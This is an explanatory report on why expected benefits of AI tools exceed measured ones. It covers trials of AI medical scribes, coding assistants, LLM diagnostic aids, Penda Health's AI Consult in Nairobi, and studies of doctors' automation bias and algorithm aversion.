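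Nearly all of the error was in people's predictions of how long a task would take with AI. They predicted 99 seconds without AI, close to the actual 94, but 43 seconds with AI, when it actually took 86. Writing the request took longer than reading the answer, and on the easiest tasks AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

In the companion paper, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people with AI reported 0.61 points less effort on a seven-point scale than people without it, although both groups took about the same time. The researchers suggest that people may mistake an easier task for a faster one. This could also apply to METR's programmers, some of whom said that AI made the work less tiring, but neither study tested the explanation directly.

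Practice did not correct the error. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do their first two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who started with AI then chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. They were also less likely to recognise that the easy tasks were faster without it. This suggests that a brief trial period may make staff more enthusiastic without making their estimates more accurate. However, the experiment covered only trivial tasks in a single session, so it doesn't show that people fail to learn over months of real work.

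### AI that drafts doctors' notes

An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor then corrects and signs it. Hospitals buy scribes mainly to save doctors time and reduce burnout, but errors in a note can mislead whoever treats the patient next.

Microsoft's product page *DAX Copilot* advertised that the company's scribe saved clinicians an average of five minutes per encounter. The figure came from Microsoft's survey of 879 clinicians who used the product, so it reflects how much time they thought they saved. When it launched a successor, Microsoft (2025) listed the five minutes among the "significant outcomes" that organisations had "already realized". Microsoft has also linked the saving to 13 additional appointment slots per clinician per month. *Improving clinician well‑being and patient experience*, a page by Nuance,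 the Microsoft subsidiary that developed DAX, puts the saving at seven minutes.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). For two months, 238 doctors in 14 specialties had DAX, a competing scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. Computer logs recorded how long they spent writing notes. Compared with the group without a scribe, doctors with Nabla reduced this time by 9.5% (interval 1.8% to 17.2%), and doctors with DAX reduced it by 1.7% (interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase). Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%.

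UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with access to Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a saving of 41 seconds. But doctors without a scribe also became 18 seconds faster over the same period, so about 23 seconds is a fairer estimate of Nabla's effect. A hospital that compared only before and after would have credited Nabla with all 41. Even if the whole gain came from the visits in which doctors used Nabla, it would be about 78 seconds for each of those visits.

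Since a note took only about four and a half minutes to write, no scribe could have saved five minutes of writing. The clinicians in Microsoft's survey may have counted other work as well, or had longer notes. Even at the favourable end of its interval, DAX would save only about 25 seconds on a four-and-a-half-minute note. The trial doesn't show that DAX is useless or that Nabla is better, because their intervals overlap.

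Doctors in both scribe groups also reported less burnout, with scores about 7% better than in the group without a scribe. They knew whether they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers, and the researchers say the finding needs confirmation in larger trials. If it holds, a hospital could reasonably buy a scribe to reduce burnout, but it should not plan on extra appointments.

Other studies found larger savings than UCLA's, but well below the advertised ones. A second randomised trial found that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American medical centres. Adoption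 was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, or one minute per patient for a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes.

Rotenstein and colleagues also found that clinicians who adopted a scribe saw about half a patient more per week. That is roughly two a month, compared with the 13 appointment slots in Microsoft's marketing, though the figures aren't quite equivalent because some of those slots might have stayed empty. At four of the five centres, eligible clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

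Doctors may also be unable to tell whether they are among those who save time. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared the survey answers of 252 doctors in San Francisco with computer logs from the 12 weeks before they adopted a scribe and a 12-week period afterwards. In the survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Across the wider group of 310 adopters, average documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much of this was due to the scribe.

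The doctors were therefore not necessarily wrong as a group, but those who reported larger savings had not reliably saved more time. The model predicted a 31% chance that a doctor whose time hadn't changed would report a significant decrease, compared with 43% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per hour. That difference could be due to chance. A manager who used such a survey to decide who should keep a licence for the AI tool would do little better than choosing at random. Asking the most satisfied doctors to see more patients could also backfire, because many may have no extra time.

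### Why estimates overshoot

*Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews trials and outside tests in programming and medicine. It also covers Epic's sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology, which did worse in outside studies than their makers had reported, and gives several reasons why benefits fall short of expectations.

People use the tools less than buyers assume. About 15% of the UCLA doctors who received a scribe never used it. In a study of another scribe, Abridge, the share of doctors using it grew from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, but the share of notes it drafted reached only 15%. A buyer who assumed that the scribe affected half of visits because half of doctors used it would overestimate its reach more than threefold.

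Benefit estimates also tend to leave out the time spent checking the tool's output. Suppose an AI scribe saves a doctor two minutes of writing per visit, checking the draft takes one minute, and doctors use the scribe in 30% of visits. A hospital that expected to save 120 seconds per visit would save an average of 18.

Checking limits the benefit however fast the AI works. Lijo expresses the limit as

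$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{H}{P + L + V}$$

where *H* is the time the task takes by hand, *P* the time spent instructing the AI, *L* the time spent waiting and *V* the time spent checking. If a report takes 90 minutes by hand, and instructing, waiting and checking take 30 minutes together, the AI can make the work at most three times as fast. Any time spent fixing errors lowers the figure further.

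Counting the time experts spend checking and redoing AI work can greatly reduce the measured speed-up, as it did in GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts. According to Lijo, the accompanying paper put GPT-5's speed-up at only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed each result and redone the failures. Review time alone would have limited the speed-up to 3.6 times.

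People can save time by not checking an AI tool's work. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a report. One spends 34 minutes on it and corrects two wrong figures, while the other approves it after six minutes and leaves the errors for someone else to deal with. An organisation that measures only speed will count the second analyst's careless checking as a benefit.

Sellers and evaluators may also measure different things. Microsoft's figure of five minutes per encounter could cover any part of a doctor's work, while the UCLA trial measured only the time spent writing notes. Measuring documentation time alone can miss work that moves to another part of the day. Lobentanzer describes a study of 99 clinicians using DAX in which documentation time fell by about 46 seconds per patient, but time spent on records after hours increased.

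Benefits also vary between users. In the San Francisco study, the doctors who had been slowest at documentation gained the most, and efficient ones gained little. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one doctor reported saving 15 minutes a day with DAX, while another found it "far less time-saving than I had anticipated". If the people who volunteer for a pilot are those with the most to gain, the average benefit in the pilot will be higher than other users should expect.

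Lobentanzer's explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing studies, and the review does not test how much each one contributes. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown in METR's study to time spent reviewing, debugging and integrating the AI's code, whereas Becker and colleagues treat the AI's unreliability as one of five likely causes. Lobentanzer also concludes that people systematically overestimate benefits, although users in the Copilot trial, which the review includes, underestimated them. There is stronger evidence that people misjudge AI's benefits than that they always overestimate them.

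### What sellers choose to publish

Users can overestimate or underestimate how much a tool helps, but sellers gain from high estimates. The publicity after the UCLA trial is consistent with this incentive. Eight days after the trial appeared online on 26 November 2025, Nabla, whose tool had done better, announced the result in *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025). On 15 December, Microsoft promoted its own scribe in a press release citing a survey of 30 users at one hospital group, who reported saving 4.15 minutes per patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI*. Each company publicised the evidence that favoured its product, which can give hospitals an unbalanced picture even if all the evidence is accurate.

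Research can also be selective. Studies that find large or clear effects are more likely to be published, which is known as publication bias. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, Coupé and Wu (2025) combined the available studies and estimated that generative AI raises productivity by 17% on average. They found some evidence that experiments give higher figures than studies of ordinary use. An earlier version of the paper, which drew on more than 1,000 estimates from 34 studies, corrected for publication bias and noted that a prominent economic forecast had relied on only two studies, whose average was 27%. A forecast based on a few striking studies can be too high even if no researcher hides a disappointing result. A buyer who picks the product with the highest figure out of many adds a similar bias.

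Three of the four researchers behind the Copilot result worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells the tool. The four stated clearly that they had tested a single standard task and that other tasks might give different results. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, the result nevertheless became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviewed, and every study of a broader population found a smaller effect.

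One of those broader studies, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined randomised experiments on 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, plus or minus roughly 20 percentage points. If they worked the same hours, each task took about 21% less time. A company that planned on the widely cited 55.8% time saving would have expected more than two and a half times as much.

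## Do better scores and better decisions lead to better outcomes for patients?

When a hospital gives its doctors a language model, patients become healthier only if the model gives good advice, someone acts on it, and the action changes the course of an illness. Researchers have tested each step, mostly with models from 2023 to 2025. The models' advice was usually good, but the gains tended to shrink from one step to the next.

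### Doctors with a model and the model alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first randomised trials of a language model as a diagnostic aid. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual sources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

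The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. On the same cases, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it (interval 2 to 30). A hospital that estimated the benefit from GPT-4's own score would have expected about eight times the doctors' gain.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 in advance, but the doctors had no training in prompting it, and some had never used a chatbot. GPT-4's score comes from only 18 answers, three for each case.

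Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They recruited 70 doctors in the winter of 2024–25 and used the same cases and marking scheme. The doctor and a customised version of GPT-4 each analysed the case. GPT-4 then set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Some doctors saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

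| Arrangement | Goh and colleagues (median score) | Everett and colleagues (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 76% | not tested |
| Doctors answer first, then see GPT-4's analysis | not tested | 82% |
| Doctors see GPT-4's analysis first | not tested | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 87% |

GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new workflow rather than to a better model. But the doctors in their trial were also more used to chatbots. The 75% also comes from doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis, and some of them might have improved their answers on a second look without any AI. This second objection doesn't apply to the doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first, whose gain was larger.

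The new workflow also had drawbacks. Among doctors who answered first, seeing GPT-4's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered it in 8%. Trials that deliberately give doctors wrong advice measure this danger more directly. GPT-4's second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. Although the researchers had told it to ignore the doctor's answers, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen those answers, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation will be too confident.

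The doctors did not outscore GPT-4 alone in either workflow. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the available studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model by itself, though they describe the evidence as highly uncertain. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise this and another recent review in *AI Consilium*. They report that clinicians with a model have on average done better than unaided clinicians at several kinds of diagnostic task, but that the size of the gain varies and publication bias is a substantial risk.

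Gains can be much larger for people who know less to begin with, so a clinic staffed by rheumatologists should expect far less improvement than medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model got 77.5% of leading diagnoses correct, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model made the correct diagnosis, compared with none of the others.

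One response to these results is to remove the doctor from some decisions. Emanuel and colleagues argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with or without AI in five kinds of mental task, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Better models make this claim more plausible than it was in 2023. But in the trials above, GPT-4 received a complete written case, including the history, examination and test results that someone has to obtain from the patient in practice.

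### When members of the public ask the model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when someone without medical training provides the information. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

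The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

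The first loss occurred because the models often had incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

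The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the surgeon Gezzer Ortega describes the problem as a communication gap rather than a knowledge gap.

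People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and most people in every group chose wrongly. Working alone, the models were much weaker at choosing what to do than at naming conditions, averaging 56.3% correct, so even perfect communication between people and models would have left many wrong answers.

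Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. On relevant questions from a standard medical exam, a model could score above 80% while people using it on the matching scenario scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the benefit. They also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult, because their accuracy on a scenario was unrelated to that of the human participants.

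The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Its participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't notice a symptom that the description left out and had less reason to persist than someone in pain. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready to advise patients directly.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Studies that use written cases can't show whether better decisions improve patients' health. The most informative evidence on this question comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of the care. They see patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often without a specialist to consult.

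Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records to advise clinical officers, who still make every decision. Each time an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks it in the background. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one means it has advice, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert means it found a serious concern, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, and the officer has to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

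Penda evaluated the tool with OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without access to it across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who checked the records for errors found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimated that, at Penda's scale, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the effect substantial.

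Errors in the records are a surrogate outcome. Korom and colleagues calculated that AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentage reductions, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 55%. But only 4.3% of their patients said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better. Most of the errors therefore either didn't prevent recovery or did harm that a phone call wouldn't reveal. For example, a patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually get better anyway.

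Among patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. Chance could explain the difference. Even if it was real, it would amount to five more recovered patients per 1,000 visits, while 72 fewer visits per 1,000 had treatment errors. Someone who assumed that each prevented error meant one more recovered patient would overestimate the benefit by a factor of about 14.

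The reduction in errors may be somewhat overestimated. The doctors judged the written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill in gaps, such as missing vital signs, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes on the same care. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors judged the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues reported all of these results, including the lack of a clear change in how patients felt.

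### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested AI Consult in a randomised trial at the same clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients after three and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had used AI.

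The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

More specific measures of care also showed little change. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of the feverish patients checked in the AI group and 79% in the other group. The tool had no clear effect on correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small, with only 315 feverish patients in total, so they could have missed real improvements.

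The effect on patients may have been small partly because officers often didn't act on the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the officers' choice about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. A hospital that knew only the quality of the alerts would have overestimated how much they would change care.

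### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult. The unadjusted counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, or about 8% more failures. But the trial's main analysis points towards a benefit, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, or about 23% fewer failures. The odds ratios can be read as these percentages because treatment failure was rare.

The likely explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, so a clinic could by chance have more officers, or busier ones, in one group. At the largest clinic, 1,088 of the 1,489 patients saw an officer with AI, compared with 90 of 675 at another. If officers with AI saw a larger share of their patients at clinics where treatment fails more often, their overall failure rate could be higher even if the tool helped at every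 clinic.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3%) | 40 failures in 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 (1.75%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis largely avoids the problem because it accounts for differences between clinics. It also accounts for differences between officers, so a few officers with many failures have less influence on the result.

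The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is still imprecise: its 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, includes both a large reduction in failures and a small increase. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimate favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

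Judging by the interval, the tool probably didn't cut failures by half (a ratio of 0.50 falls just outside it) or raise them by more than about 8%. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure", but a reduction of a quarter or a third would fit their data well. It would be more accurate to say that the trial did not establish a reduction.

The two versions of the result can leave very different impressions. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from one of the institutions involved, gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both noted that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but neither gave both the raw rates and the percentage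 decrease.

### Why rare outcomes need enormous trials

The trial had too few patients to detect a moderate benefit. Agweyu and colleagues attribute this partly to a lower failure rate than they had anticipated, but they had planned for a rate of 2% without AI, and the actual rate was 2.0%. They were more optimistic about the tool, and chose the size of the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have required AI Consult to prevent half of all failures.

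A standard approximation gives the number of patients needed in each group for 80% power:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ is the rate of the outcome without the tool and *p*₂ the rate with it. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the expected effect roughly quadruples the number of patients. If the tool prevents the same proportion of cases, an outcome that is half as common requires about twice as many patients. The trial's planners multiplied the total by 1.5 because they randomised officers rather than individual patients. The totals below include that allowance but not one for patients who drop out.

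| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, halved | 2% | 1% | about 6,900 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| Treatment failure, reduced by 13% | 2% | 1.74% | about 128,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death, reduced by a quarter | 0.4% | 0.3% | about 164,000 |

The 13% in the third row is the reduction in treatment errors that Korom and colleagues found. If failures also fell by 13%, a trial would need about 13 times as many patients as this one enrolled.

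Hospitalisation and death matter most, but only 14 patients with AI and 17 without it had either outcome. The interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool preventing most of these events or nearly doubling them. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that AI Consult had caused any of these events, but they warn that the trial could not measure rare harms precisely.

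The researchers considered extending the trial to study these outcomes, but independent calculations showed that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that the number was about 139,000. Enrolling that many at the original trial's pace would take more than three years, and the model would be out of date long before the end. Few clinic networks could run a trial this large for every new tool, although researchers have run trials of this size on image-reading AI in breast screening.

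Most buyers will therefore have to rely on surrogate outcomes, such as the quality of notes. A trial of ordinary size that reports no harm should not reassure them much.

### The case for AI Consult

There are good reasons to think AI Consult could be more useful than the main result suggests. Many patients in primary care have illnesses that go away without treatment, so better decisions can help only the patients whose recovery depends on them. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's press release that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may therefore change few outcomes.

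Penda was also already a well-run network. Before it used any language model, it had introduced quality measures, including automatic reminders for common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national level of 40% to over 90%. Penda also audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback. A clinic without these safeguards might have more errors for AI to prevent, but it might also be less able to introduce the tool properly. Penda needed months of adjustments and active encouragement of its staff to make the tool useful.

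Fourteen days is too short to detect some benefits. Better treatment of high blood pressure, for instance, prevents strokes over years. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She believes she would otherwise have sent him home. If so, the tool may have greatly improved his life, but he might not have had a treatment failure within two weeks even if she had sent him home. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, or how often an alert distracts an officer from something important.

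The trial used GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models by mid-2025. Penda chose it partly because it answered quickly enough to be useful during a visit. Newer models may give better advice, but 92% of the red alerts reviewed were already appropriate, and the officers fully followed only a fifth of them. A better model would help more if officers acted on its advice more often.

Finally, the tool was cheap. The model cost four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient with AI than without it (interval 4 to 25 cents). Agweyu and colleagues compared antibiotic spending only after the trial and examined several types of medicine, which makes a chance finding more likely. The four-cent figure also excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software and training staff. Still, if the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right,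 the model costs about $8 for each failure it prevents. A clinic might reasonably accept that price without firm proof of a benefit, provided it keeps looking for harm.

The trial could have missed a benefit for these reasons, but they aren't evidence that one exists, and some of them would apply equally to a useless tool. Mateen described the findings as "reassuring but also sobering".

### A trial that improved a service

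A much smaller trial can be enough if the tool is meant to change something that happens at every visit. The clearest positive result of this kind from 2026 comes from two hospitals in western China, where many patients see a specialist without seeing a general doctor first. The specialist has a few minutes to find out what is wrong.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It asks about symptoms and medical history, then writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The researchers developed it with patients, nurses, doctors and community health workers, and included features for people who have difficulty reading. They randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the specialist.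 The final analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields.

| Outcome | Chatbot alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (1–5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Usefulness of the referral report, rated by specialists (1–5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with the chatbot, and the confidence interval (22.7% to 34.8%) excludes a trivial effect. Patients who used it without help from staff did as well as those who had help, so a hospital may not need extra employees to run it. The chatbot asked the questions and a specialist judged the answers, so these patients didn't have to interpret a diagnosis themselves, unlike the participants in the study by Bean and colleagues.

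The specialists' time saving falls slightly, to about 24%, if it includes the time they spent reading the reports, which was about 15 seconds for a chatbot report and four for an ordinary one. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time increased. Specialists in the trial saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but the researchers did not randomly choose which specialists took part.

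The ratings are less reliable than the times. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot. The ordinary reports gave the specialist only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary would have seemed more useful. A hospital that already receives detailed referral letters should expect a smaller improvement.

Shorter consultations benefit patients only if specialists don't miss more problems as a result. Tao and colleagues compared the specialists' notes and found no systematic differences between the groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence that the chatbot did not distort the specialists' decisions, but the trial's main outcomes did not include whether patients recovered.

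## Do the people in charge catch the AI's mistakes?

Most plans to use AI in medicine or public administration leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight, though AI Frontiers points out that such rules don't address how AI changes the overseer's judgement.

An average gain can hide cases where the AI misled someone, so researchers have to look separately at the cases where it was wrong. Those who did found that doctors and nurses missed many of its mistakes.

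### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because a faulty sensor reports a fire. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, like a nurse who overlooks a patient who is getting worse because the software rated the patient's risk as low.

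The idea of automation bias comes from research on aviation, where crews supervise autopilots and warning systems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automated and decision-support systems. They found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it. They also described complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because other tasks compete for their attention, and found that simple practice did not eliminate it. A hospital that buys AI to save time may make complacency more likely if it fills that time with other work.

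Errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it, are harder to detect. If a clinical officer in Nairobi trusted one of AI Consult's green marks and missed an infection, a review of the tool's red alerts would not reveal the error. Most of the evidence below concerns wrong advice, which is easier for researchers to insert deliberately and to count.

### Doctors with deliberately flawed advice

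*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical news service.

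| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score on each by about 28 points.

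Some of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than from receiving wrong advice, because the comparison group received good advice on the same three cases. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled by wrong advice, but not whether the course helped. It also doesn't show how often doctors go wrong in practice, since few hospitals would use an AI that made serious errors in half of its cases.

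In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the advice did not remove the effect.

### What an average gain can hide

Errors that arise naturally are better evidence of what a hospital should expect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a tool that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used. Its answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

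Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts make it possible to sort all 736 decisions by whether the AI was right.

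| Doctor's first answer → final answer | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 467 | 31 |
| Right → wrong | 6 | 17 |
| Wrong → right | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 61 | 44 |

When the AI was wrong, the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases, or about a third. In all 31, they had started with the right answer.

The doctors also finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. They made 215 errors alone and 128 with CORA, while CORA by itself would have made 92. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more errors than accepting bad advice did. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the topic find such "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. It also reports that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The clinical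 officers in Nairobi likewise ignored many valid alerts.

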